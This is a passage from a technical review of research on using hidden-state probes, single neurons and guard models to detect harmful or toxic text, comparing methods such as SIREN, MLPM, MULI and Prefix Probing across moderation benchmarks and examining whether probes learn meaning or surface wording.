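and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were again highly accurate, so the first direction was not the only one that separated the classes. Shah and colleagues think each category may have a more complex, nonlinear structure. The small dataset suggests a duller explanation. Ten harmful questions and ten ordinary instructions differ in many ways, and a second probe can use a difference that the first one didn't need.

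The probes' highest-scoring words also cast doubt on the shared direction's meaning. On sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, nine of the top ten words for "weapon" at layer 16 were also in the top ten for "data theft" at layer 19. The shared words included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman", which look more like news vocabulary than words about weapons or data theft.

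The probes did poorly on new data. Shah and colleagues combined all 55 into one classifier by taking the highest score, then tested it on 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems. Average accuracy was only 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though harmful requests are easy to tell apart from mathematics problems. At the earliest and latest layers, the classifier tended to label harmful requests as safe.

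Maruyama and Pace used a hundred times as many examples per category and found several related directions. They studied 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published copies of the model from many stages of its training. Their harmful examples came from the seven most common categories in BeaverTails: violence, hate speech, discrimination, privacy violation, drug abuse, financial crime and non-violent crime. Each category's direction was the difference between the average hidden state of 1,000 harmful examples at layer 15 and the average for harmless Alpaca prompts at the same layer.

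The directions for violence, drugs, financial crime and non-violent crime formed a fairly tight cluster, and the violence direction was also close to one for general harm. Hate speech and discrimination, the categories most similar to harassment, were further from the cluster, and privacy was the clearest outlier. This arrangement changed most in early pretraining and then stayed broadly stable. When OLMo's developers fine-tuned the model on example conversations, hate speech and privacy moved somewhat closer to general harm, but the seven directions stayed separate.

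Maruyama and Pace conclude that the model has a shared component of harmfulness plus a persistent component for each category. This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' numbers, since a large shared component can dominate a rank calculation even when smaller components remain. But part of this arrangement was already visible at step zero, before the model had learned anything, so some of it must come from the wording of the BeaverTails examples.

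### The untrained network

Maruyama and Pace's directions already had very high AUROC on held-out BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts at or near step zero of OLMo's training. The model's weights are random at step zero, so a probe that depended on the model understanding violence should do no better than chance.

The likely mechanism is simple. An untrained network still gives each token its own vector, although a random one, and the layers pass a scrambled mixture of these vectors along. Ignoring the scrambling, if the vector for word v is e_v, and v appears n_v times in a text of T words, the average hidden state is

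h = (1/T) Σ n_v e_v

and a probe's score is

w · h = (1/T) Σ n_v (w · e_v)

This is a weighted word count. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions overlap very little, so a suitable vector w can give "stab" a high weight and "recipe" a low one. Any two datasets with different vocabularies will therefore look separable, even if the network is untrained.

Maruyama and Pace tested this explanation by having a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words while keeping their meaning. At early checkpoints, AUROC for some categories fell from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum even in the untrained network, so the classes in those categories must still have differed in some way that could be detected without understanding the text.

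One possible source is the difference between the rewriting instructions for harmful and harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, the rewriting model was instructed to match the training set's average length and distribution of punctuation, and it was allowed to use clinical terms or obscure slang. For harmless prompts, it was instructed to use formal or technical alternatives, with no conditions on length or punctuation. The rewritten classes could therefore differ in length, punctuation and register, and these differences might show up in random vectors.

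A stricter test used matched pairs from an earlier probe study by Wang and colleagues, who had replaced the harmful content in requests with something benign while keeping the sentence structure. On these pairs, the untrained network scored close to chance, and AUROC rose over training roughly as expected if the model were learning about harm. Paraphrasing the benign versions as well raised the untrained network's scores again, so sentence form alone can be enough to distinguish the classes. These tests measured harm in general, so they can't show how much of the violence result was due to a shortcut.

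Shuffling the labels, a more familiar control, would not have revealed the problem. Maruyama and Pace shuffled the "safe" and "unsafe" labels at random and repeated the whole procedure 20 times, which gave a mean AUROC of 0.512. This control tests whether a probe appears to find a pattern when there is none, whereas the untrained network tests whether finding a real pattern in the dataset requires a trained model. A moderation team can run the untrained-network control with little compute by initialising a copy of its model with random weights and training the same probe on it.

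A high AUROC on familiar data therefore shows that a weighted sum of hidden-state values can separate these two sets of texts. The probe may still fail on texts that differ in other ways. At their default threshold, the probes Tsatsos trained on XSTest flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, depending on the model.

Two results from OLMo are better evidence than a high score on familiar data that trained models represent harm. In the fine-tuned checkpoints, AUROC was high even on the reworded prompts. Directions from about 80,000 training steps onward also worked on later checkpoints, including the finished chatbot. Directions from the first 10,000 steps worked during pretraining but lost accuracy after fine-tuning.

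Directions from later in training also changed what the model did. Maruyama and Pace added them to the finished chatbot's residual stream and counted how often it refused a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, which it normally did about 31% of the time. Pushing the hidden states towards harm made the refusal rate very high, at times almost 100%, while pushing them the other way reduced it only modestly. Whether the chatbot refuses evidently depends partly on this direction.

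Shah and colleagues' interventions are harder to interpret. Subtracting their dominant direction cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak, AutoDAN, from 94% to 50%. If the direction points towards harm, this conflicts with the OLMo result, where moving away from harm made refusals slightly rarer. But the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so unless Shah and colleagues fixed it, subtracting their direction might have meant adding harmfulness in Maruyama and Pace's sense. Removing a direction doesn't depend on its sign, and it had almost no effect. The share of safe replies to 100 harmful prompts rose from 89% to 91% whether they removed the dominant direction or all 55, so the chatbot's safe behaviour did not depend much on the directions the probes had found.

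### Which layers hold the information

The studies above sort texts into harmful and harmless. Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (*Aligned Probing*, 2026) instead predicted degrees of toxicity, and compared what models' hidden states encode about toxicity with what the models then write. They define toxic text as text likely to make people leave a discussion, and score it with the Perspective API, a widely used automated service that gives separate scores for general toxicity, profanity, insults, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language.

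More than 20 models each wrote 25 continuations for each of 22,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Linear probes then predicted toxicity scores from the hidden states at each layer, averaged over either the opening or the continuation. The table shows the highest correlation between predicted and actual scores at any layer for each of six pretrained models with seven or eight billion parameters.

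| Hidden states from | Toxicity predicted | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Opening | 0.83 |
| Continuation | Opening | 0.73 |
| Continuation | Continuation | 0.72 |
| Opening | Most toxic of the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

While a model writes, its hidden states carry as much information about the toxicity of the text it has read as about the toxicity of its own text. If abusive prompts and abusive replies tend to occur together in the training data, a probe trained on chatbot replies can learn to detect abusive prompts instead of abusive replies. It would then flag polite refusals of abusive users.

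Toxicity was most readable in the first third of the layers, then gradually less so. This seems to contradict Tillman and Mossing, who chose a layer three quarters of the way up, and Shah and colleagues, whose five best layers for new data were 11, 12, 16, 19 and 24 of 32. Pooling probably explains much of the difference. A probe that averages over all tokens can use early layers, where individual words are still distinct, while a last-token probe depends on information from earlier tokens, which takes more layers to reach the last one. Waldis and colleagues' own results show such a delay: at the continuation's tokens, information about the opening took six layers to reach a correlation of 0.60. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a classifier, SIREN, that uses probes at all layers and so doesn't need a single best one.

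The best layer also depends on the kind of toxicity. Sexually explicit language was most readable in the lowest layers, while identity attacks were most readable later, at layer 7. Waldis and colleagues also compared each opening's toxicity score with that of its most toxic single word. For profanity and sexually explicit language, the word tended to score higher than the whole opening. For insults, identity attacks and threats, the whole opening scored about the same as the word or higher, which suggests that these categories depend more on context. For example, "If you want to kill ...", one of the threats in the data, could continue as a threat or as advice about killing weeds.

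Threats, the category closest to violence, were also harder to predict from the hidden states than general toxicity. Waldis and colleagues attribute this to context, but the scarcity of threats in the data may also contribute. The average threat score was 0.04, compared with 0.10 for insults and 0.19 for general toxicity. When nearly all scores are close to zero, small errors can lower a correlation considerably, even if the model represents real threats well.

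The pretrained models continued each toxic opening 25 times, and the highest scores among those continuations averaged 0.54 for threats, 0.57 for insults and 0.55 for identity attacks. These averages were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.20 higher than those for the human continuations, but the highest of 25 scores tends to be higher than the score of a single human continuation.

Models wrote more of the kinds of toxicity that their hidden states encoded most strongly, with correlations of up to 0.81. However, the models that retained the most information while writing about the toxicity of the opening they were given produced the least toxic text, with a correlation of −0.89 for toxic openings. Both figures rest on few data points, six kinds of toxicity for the first and about a dozen models for the second. The second may mostly reflect instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into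 a chatbot. Tuned models encoded more about the toxicity of their input, especially for threats and insults, and their worst continuations of toxic openings had an average toxicity score of 0.33, compared with 0.62 for pretrained models.

To test whether a model's internal information about a prompt's toxicity affects what it writes, Waldis and colleagues skipped one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 10, in a pretrained OLMo model. The model's text became more toxic by about 2 points out of 100 on average, and by 6.2 points when they skipped layer 7. Profanity rose by up to 16 points, while threats barely changed. They conclude that this information helps a model avoid toxic text. However, skipping a layer removes everything it computes, so the increase might come from general damage to the model.

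In smaller experiments, compressing the models to four bits per weight, a common way to save memory, had very little effect on the information a probe could read. Rewording the instruction that asked for a continuation also had very little effect, although the toxicity of the models' text varied with the wording. Detoxifying a model with DPO, which trains it further on preferred and rejected replies, removed a substantial amount of the information, especially from the upper layers. A team that updates its chatbot this way should therefore retest any probe attached to those layers.

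### Single neurons as detectors

All these probes need labelled examples, which can easily mislead, as the untrained network shows. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to detect harmful text without fitting anything to labels. They looked at individual neurons in the models' MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. A neuron computes a single number, its activation a, and adds a × v to the residual stream, where v is a fixed vector. Since only a changes with the text, it can serve directly as a score.

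Choosing among a model's many thousands of neurons is difficult. Shone and Dunlap used three kinds of evidence about each neuron: the passages that activate it most strongly, an automatically written description of those passages, and a readout of what its vector contributes to the model's output. Either an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude or a simple similarity search then picked neurons that matched the category.

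The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A team could use such neurons as a first filter for a new category while it collects labels. Nobody fits these neurons to a moderation dataset, so they can't learn its quirks, such as the contrast between BeaverTails and Alpaca. The person or agent who chooses a neuron can still misjudge what it responds to.

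Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because the same neuron often activates on unrelated inputs. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap argue that this objection is weaker than it seems, because neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This consistent output helps someone trying to understand the model, but a moderator who used the neuron's activation to detect discussion of password cracking would also flag text about the Gospel writer.

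## Probes against guard models on public benchmarks

Tillman and Mossing didn't train a guard model for comparison with their probes, but several other studies have compared probes with existing guard models on public datasets. Most report that the probes match or beat the guard models. These results depend heavily on each system's training data. Nearly all the studies merge violence, harassment and every other category into a single "unsafe" label.

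### Two forerunners from 2024

*Legilimens* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) attaches a three-layer network to the last layer of chat models with six or seven billion parameters. To judge a request, the network reads the hidden state from which the model produces the first token of its reply. To judge a reply, it reads the hidden state from which the model produces the end-of-reply marker, because that state can reflect both the request and the whole reply.

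The researchers trained a separate classifier on each of eight datasets and compared it with seven other moderation systems. Their classifiers were the most accurate on seven datasets. On the eighth, BeaverTails, their classifier scored 88.1% and the guard model BeaverDam scored 89.5%. BeaverDam's developers had trained it on BeaverTails, so the most accurate system on each of the eight datasets had been trained on that dataset.

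Their highest accuracy, 99.6%, came from a mixture of BeaverTails and ordinary instructions from Alpaca-GPT4. Maruyama and Pace's untrained network could already detect a similar contrast, so the result is weak evidence that the classifier recognises harm.

*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes MULI, which uses output scores instead of hidden states. Before a chat model replies, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come first. "Sorry" and "Cannot" tend to get higher logits after a toxic request, even if the model then complies. MULI converts the logits to log-odds, standardises them, and fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, λ Σ|wⱼ|, which sets many of the weights to zero. The resulting classifier, like Tillman and Mossing's zero-shot score, is close to a linear probe on the last layer.

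Hu and colleagues argue that even a 5% false positive rate is unacceptable in practice, so they report how many toxic requests each method catches at much lower rates. On ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot, MULI caught 42.5% of toxic requests at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, caught 5.3%, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 6.1%. If one request in 200 were toxic, about 68% of MULI's flags would be correct, compared with 21% of Llama Guard's. These figures are imprecise, because 0.1% of the 4,721 harmless test requests is only four or five requests.

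Hu and colleagues had trained MULI on other ToxicChat requests. When they trained it instead on a different collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, it caught 33.4% of ToxicChat's toxic requests, still far more than Llama Guard. When they trained it on ToxicChat and tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, it caught 31.3% of the toxic requests, about half as many as OpenAI's service (63.7%).

### SIREN

*LLM Safety From Within* describes SIREN, a classifier that uses hidden states from every layer of its base model. The paper compares SIREN with guard models fine-tuned from the same base models, so a better base model can't explain a difference in results. For example, it compares SIREN on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with Qwen3Guard-4B.

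They build SIREN in five steps:

1. At each layer l, average the hidden states over all tokens to get one vector, x_l.
2. Train a linear probe on x_l with the same kind of L1 penalty as MULI, so that coordinates of little use get weights at or near zero.
3. Rank the coordinates by the absolute size of their weights, and keep the heaviest until they account for a share η of the total. The developers call these coordinates "safety neurons" and set η between 0.6 and 0.9.
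4. Give each layer a weight α_l = (f_l − f_min) / (f_max − f_min), where f_l is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data. The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0, which removes it.
5. Multiply the kept coordinates by their layers' weights, join them into one long vector, and train a small neural network on it.

The selection in step 3 makes the classifier smaller but hardly changes its accuracy. On Llama-3.2-1B, setting η to 0.9 keeps 4,214 of 32,706 coordinates and gives an average F1 of 85.8, compared with 85.7 for keeping them all.

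SIREN had the higher average with all four base models, and by the developers' count it needs about a quarter of a guard model's computation. These are the F1 scores, in percent, for the two larger models:

| Benchmark | SIREN on Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard-4B | SIREN on Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.2 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 85.3 |
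| Aegis | 82.9 | 78.2 | 82.9 | 67.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.3 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 93.2 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 86.2 |
| BeaverTails | 84.3 | 80.1 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 86.7 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN scored lower than Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, and did so again when both systems used the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. SIREN's average score is 3.3 points higher than Qwen3Guard-4B's, but the lead falls to 1.7 points without OpenAI Moderation, the dataset that Markov and colleagues released.

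On Qwen3-4B, the best linear probe on a single layer used a middle layer and reached an average F1 of about 79, roughly four points below the guard model Qwen3Guard-4B. SIREN scored about eight points higher than that probe, but it uses both many layers and a nonlinear classifier, and its developers didn't test these two changes separately.

They also tested SIREN on Think, a dataset it had not trained on. To build Think, the Qwen team gave harmful prompts to three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and annotators marked where the text became unsafe. SIREN on Llama-3.1-8B beat the matching guard model by an average of 11.2 F1 points. Llama Guard 3 1B did no better than chance, while SIREN on the matching Llama model worked well.

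For a streaming version of this test, the developers averaged the hidden states up to each new token and applied the same classifier without further training. They checked whether the classifier had flagged a trace by the end of the marked unsafe passage, and again up to 256 tokens later. At every point, SIREN had caught more unsafe traces than Qwen3Guard-Stream, which the Qwen team trained for token-by-token use. However, the test contained only unsafe traces, so false alarms could not lower a classifier's score. SIREN also did better on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than on the larger one, and its developers have no firm explanation.

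### Prototypes and learned attention

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, also combine layers, but their method, MLPM, has much less to train. At each layer, they average the last-token vectors of the harmful training prompts to get a prototype, μ_harm, and those of the safe prompts to get μ_safe. They then measure how far a new prompt's vector h lies from each prototype using the Mahalanobis distance:

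d_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here c is either class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors vary around their prototypes. This distance gives less weight to directions in which prompts of the same class already differ a lot. Because both classes share the same Σ, the terms that are quadratic in h cancel when one squared distance is subtracted from the other:

d_safe² − d_harm² = 2(μ_harm − μ_safe)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

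The boundary between the two classes is therefore the same as for a linear probe with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_safe). The builder can calculate these weights directly instead of searching for them. Maruyama and Pace's directions were also differences between averages, but without the Σ⁻¹ correction.

MLPM turns the distances at each layer into a probability of harm, then learns a weighted sum of these probabilities, with an L1 penalty that drops most layers. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model, replacing ordinary distance with Mahalanobis distance at the last layer raised average F1 from 77.2 to 86.3. Adding more layers raised it to 88.3. Across four models, the extra layers added 0.6 to 3.4 points. This is well below SIREN's eight-point gain, which suggests that some of that gain came from SIREN's nonlinear classifier, although the two methods also pool tokens differently.

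Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on WildGuardMix and tested it on eight sets of prompts. On OLMo 2 7B it averaged 90.2, higher than the best guard model, WildGuard, which averaged 88.9. On the Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 models it averaged 88.3, 87.6 and 86.0, below WildGuard but above the other four guards.

Three of the eight test sets are poor tests for false alarms. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful prompts, and 2,000 of the 2,210 WildJailbreak prompts are harmful. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100, 100 and 95 on them. On the other five sets, MLPM on OLMo 2 still leads WildGuard, 85.1 to 83.1. But the Mistral and Qwen3 versions score 81.6 and 79.7, below another guard model, Granite Guardian, at 81.8.

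Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured false alarms separately on seven collections of ordinary prompts. With the Llama chat model, MLPM wrongly flagged an average of 0.8% of the prompts. With a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model, it flagged 51% of the MMLU exam questions but almost none of the coding and school mathematics problems. A team that moves a probe method to a new model should therefore check for false alarms on several kinds of harmless text.

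A filter that blocks more attacks usually also refuses more legitimate requests. When MLPM was placed in front of a Mistral chat model, the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful reply fell from 78% to 16%, and the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 1.9% to 6.2%. WildGuard classified the replies, so the figures include any classification errors.

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, let the probe learn which tokens and layers to use. It first combines the token vectors at each layer into a summary vector, then combines the layer summaries into one vector for a linear classifier. They compared three ways of combining vectors. The simplest takes their mean or maximum. The second, a scoring gate, learns a vector u, gives each vector xᵢ the score sᵢ = tanh(u · xᵢ), and weights xᵢ in proportion to exp(sᵢ). This gate resembles the attention-pooled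 probe that Kantamneni and colleagues tested. The third is multi-head self-attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different tokens.

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the gate can't give any token more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. In a long message of 300 tokens, this limits a single token to about 2.4% of the sum, even if it is the only threatening word. This may be one reason self-attention did better. On ToxicChat, with Llama-3.2-3B as the base model, simple pooling reached an F1 of 73.5, the gate 80.5 and self-attention 84.5. The order was the same with two larger models. Self-attention adds about 35 million trainable parameters, compared with 100,000 for the gate.

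### Comparing refusals with agreements

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, use a model's outputs, as MULI does, but score whole openings of a reply instead of its first token. One set of openings, R, resembles refusals ("I'm sorry, but ..."), and the other, A, resembles agreement ("Of course, ..."). For a request x, the score is

s(x) = mean over r in R of [log P(r | x) / |r|] − mean over a in A of [log P(a | x) / |a|]

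where |r| and |a| are the lengths of the openings in tokens. A high score means that the model finds a refusal relatively likely, even if it would not actually refuse. The model doesn't have to generate any text, and it can reuse its stored calculations for the request.

Yang and colleagues search for good openings using a few dozen labelled prompts. They build candidates token by token and keep those whose average log-probability differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. On Qwen3-8B, hand-written openings gave an AUROC of 0.299, well below guessing, while those found by the search gave 0.840. Qwen3 is a reasoning model, and they found that openings did not transfer well between reasoning models and ordinary chat models.

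On five datasets, Prefix Probing with Qwen2.5-72B averaged an F1 of 86.1, while Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard both averaged 85.6. There were large differences on individual datasets. Prefix Probing beat Qwen3Guard-8B 79.3 to 68.6 on OpenAI Moderation, but lost 81.5 to 89.7 on the WildGuardMix test set, which includes many jailbreaks.

Llama-3.1-70B averaged 86.7 when Yang and colleagues asked it directly whether each text was harmful, higher than any of the nine guards they tested. Prefix Probing slightly exceeded direct prompting on three of the eight models, although Yang and colleagues treat prompting as the upper limit on what a model can detect. The comparison also includes a hidden-state classifier, HSF, which averaged only 73 to 76. HSF was designed to catch jailbreaks, so its low scores don't establish that hidden states are less useful than outputs for general moderation.

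### How much the training data matters

SIREN's developers trained it on the training portions of all seven benchmarks, a total of 236,528 examples, but ran the guard models as released. The benchmarks follow different policies. A classifier trained on thousands of examples labelled under a benchmark's policy can learn how that benchmark's annotators treat borderline cases, whereas a guard model applies the policy its own developers chose.

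Meyoyan and Del Corro's results give an idea of how much this is worth. They tested their probes on ToxicChat after training them either on ToxicChat or on WildGuardMix:

| Way of combining tokens and layers | F1 after training on ToxicChat | F1 after training on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Scoring gate | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 84.5 | 72.9 |

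Changing the training data lowered scores by 11.6 to 20.2 points, several times SIREN's average lead over Qwen3Guard-4B. ToxicChat may be unusually hard to transfer to, but training on the benchmark could easily account for a three-point lead.

An experiment in the appendix to *LLM Safety From Within* supports the same conclusion. The developers trained SIREN on the guard models' hidden states, which raised the average F1 of Qwen3Guard-4B from 83.4 to 87.6 and that of Llama Guard 3 8B from 77.0 to 87.1. The guards' weights did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the new classifier. SIREN scored less than one point lower when trained on the general models' hidden states. The guards' hidden states therefore seem to contain at least as much useful information as the general models', and SIREN's lead over the released guards is probably due in large part to training on the benchmarks'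 labels. Using all the layers may also have helped. Fine-tuning a guard on the same 236,528 examples would help to separate the two effects, but the developers didn't do this.

The OpenAI Moderation result is especially hard to interpret. Other researchers test on all 1,680 passages, but SIREN's developers trained on 1,344 of them, exactly 80%, which leaves at most 336 for both tuning and testing. In the two smaller models, replacing equal layer weights with the weights from step 4 raised F1 by about four points on this benchmark, but by no more than 1.1 on the other five for which the developers report both scores. Large changes like this are more likely with a small test set.

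The developers also point out that SIREN balances precision and recall on every benchmark, while the guard models flag too much on some and too little on others. They suggest this is because general models contain a consistent concept of harm. A simpler explanation is that SIREN learned from each benchmark how often to flag. Its results on Think are better evidence that it learned something general, since none of its training data came from that dataset.

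WildGuard allows a fairer comparison because its developers fine-tuned it from Mistral 7B on WildGuardMix, the same data that MLPM used. On a Mistral chat model, Chrabąszcz and colleagues got an average of 87.6, compared with WildGuard's 88.9. Meyoyan and Del Corro also trained their probe on WildGuardMix, using Llama-3.2-3B. It scored 88.6 on the WildGuardMix test set, compared with WildGuard's published 88.9. On ToxicChat, which was new to both systems, the probe scored 72.9 and WildGuard 70.8. They caution that this comparison is only indicative because the systems differ in architecture and training data.

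When trained on similar data, a good probe comes close to a fine-tuned guard model and sometimes beats it, depending on the base model. This is impressive for a classifier that leaves the chatbot unchanged, but it doesn't show that hidden states contain information about harm that fine-tuning can't use.

Training on the benchmark is also closer to how a platform would use a probe. A platform with its own rules and several thousand labelled messages can train a probe on those messages in hours, whereas fine-tuning a guard takes more computation and expertise. MLPM was already competitive on WildGuardMix with about 1,000 examples. Comparing a probe trained on the platform's own labels with a guard as released is therefore realistic for such a platform, but misleading for one that has no labels or whose users keep finding new forms of abuse. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that probes may fail silently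 on categories of harm missing from their training data, and that a dedicated guard may still be necessary where threats change quickly.

### Scores from different papers

Khatri and colleagues trained their final-layer network on each benchmark's training data and took the guards' scores from other papers. This probe reached an F1 of 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0, compared with 81.9 for WildGuard and 77.3 for Llama Guard 3. On BeaverTails it scored 82.7, below WildGuard (84.4), GPT-4 (86.1) and BeaverDam (89.9).

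How good the AEGIS result looks depends on which guard models the probe is compared with. Khatri and colleagues left out Qwen3Guard, whose 8B version scored an F1 of 83.1 on the same benchmark in tests by Yang and colleagues, almost level with the probe. The BeaverTails labels apply to replies, but Khatri and colleagues describe giving the model prompts, so it is unclear whether their probe had access to the replies it was supposed to judge.

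Their highest score, an F1 of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, comes from only the dataset's "vanilla" prompts, which ask for something directly. They left out the adversarial prompts, so the score doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks. They say they wanted to classify intent, and they don't compare this score with those of guards tested on other prompts.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even for the same guard and dataset. Llama Guard 3 8B scores 72.2 on ToxicChat in the SIREN study and 54.1 in the MLPM study. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of measure. The SIREN study reports macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and safe texts. Most ToxicChat requests are safe and easy to recognise as such. A classifier that scores 54 on the harmful class and 95 on the safe one has a macro F1 of about 75.

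A guard model's score also depends on its settings. Qwen3Guard counts texts it labels "controversial" as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Yang and colleagues used strict mode and measured an F1 of 88.5 for the 0.6B version on Aegis. SIREN's developers report a recall of only 63% for the same guard on Aegis, which would limit its F1 on the harmful class to 77.3 even with perfect precision. The two teams must have used different settings or different test items, and the resulting gap is larger than SIREN's average lead over the guard.

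### Violence and harassment on their own

An overall score can hide a weakness in one category. If a tenth of the unsafe texts in a benchmark are harassment, a classifier that catches only half of the harassment and 95% of the rest will still catch 90.5% overall. Some guards do vary this much across categories. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of moderation systems, Llama Guard 4 detected 42% of harmful items in its weakest category and 87% in its strongest. Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode varied much less, from 85% to 100%.

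The SIREN, MLPM and Prefix Probing studies report no separate accuracy for violence or harassment. Wu and colleagues come closest, having trained separate classifiers for several kinds of abuse on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. Threats are the closest of these to violence, and insults and identity attacks overlap with harassment. The last column estimates each classifier's precision if 0.5% of comments belonged to its category, which is close to the rates of violence and harassment that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic.

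| Category | AUROC | False positive rate | Share missed | Precision at a 0.5% violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.975 | 2.2% | 15.8% | 16% |
| Insult | 0.969 | 9.2% | 9.1% | 5% |
| Identity attack | 0.988 | 1.7% | 12.3% | 21% |

Despite the high AUROC values, most flags at these thresholds would be wrong in all three categories. For insults, only about one flag in 20 would be right. A stricter threshold would improve precision but miss more abuse, and Wu and colleagues don't report how much more. They also give no results for guard models on the individual categories, so their figures don't show whether a probe or a guard model is better at detecting threats.

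SIREN's developers say their method could support several categories at once, but they leave this for future work. This is difficult partly because benchmarks divide harm into categories in different ways. Merging the categories into "safe" and "unsafe" lets researchers compare systems across seven or eight benchmarks.

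## Do probes read meaning or surface wording?

On most benchmarks, harmful texts differ from harmless ones in both wording and meaning, so a probe can score well by learning either difference. To tell which one a probe has learned, researchers have changed what a text asks for while keeping its wording or topic, or changed single words while keeping the request. Most of these experiments use requests to a chatbot, but the problem also affects posts and comments, where a threat and a news report about it can share most of their words.

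### Harmless requests in a harmful form

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, trained to separate harmful requests from harmless Alpaca instructions using the last layer's hidden state at the last token. The table gives the range of percentage accuracy across the seven models, first on held-out items from the training datasets and then on three new datasets.

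| Harmful training set | Training datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

The new datasets each contain only one class, so the last two columns show the share of harmful requests that the probes caught. The probes missed most of them. Probes on larger models did not reliably catch more, and those on Llama's 70-billion-parameter model caught fewer than those on its 8-billion-parameter model.

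Low accuracy at a fixed threshold could mean either that the probes had stopped ranking harmful requests above harmless ones or that all the scores had dropped. The failure also isn't inevitable, since Smith and colleagues' linear probe remained almost perfect on unseen datasets.

Wang and colleagues then tried a Naive Bayes classifier, which uses how often words and short phrases occur in each class. Its accuracy on held-out items from the training datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so vocabulary alone is nearly enough to separate the classes in these datasets. They did not test this classifier on new datasets, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have failed there as badly as the probes.

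In their most direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something benign but kept the form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The new texts are harmless, but probes on three of the models labelled 63% to 92% of them harmful. Some of the texts are odd because the instructions asked for words that resembled the originals and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Even so, a moderator would not mistake them for dangerous requests.

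When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench requests to remove their typical phrasing, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. This is good evidence that the phrasing had caused the false alarms. But Wang and colleagues don't report paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way, so the probes might pass any request with unfamiliar phrasing, harmful or not.

They argue that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. When asked directly, three of the models correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the items in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. But these datasets are easy to tell apart, and the comparison leaves out the cleaned requests, where understanding would matter most. Maruyama and Pace provide better evidence. They found that a trained model's hidden states separate the original requests from the cleaned ones, while an untrained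 network's do not.

### Trigger words

Phrasing was not the only cue. Wang and colleagues' probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts.

An experiment on refusals suggests how one word can have such an effect. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, appended a harmful word such as "bomb" to a prompt, then a neutral word of the same length such as "garden", and subtracted the resulting hidden states. They did this for 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, at the last tokens before the model's reply. For prompt p and word pair w, they split the difference into four parts:

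D(p,w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p,w)

Here μ is the shift common to all prompts and words, A depends on the prompt, B on the word, and I on the combination. In Qwen3.5-4B, μ made up 30% of the total squared size of the differences, twice as much as B, but at the harmful word, 70% to 88% of the total was specific to the word. A probe on the last token may therefore detect that an alarming word appeared without much information about which one, which would make it harder to distinguish harassment from violence.

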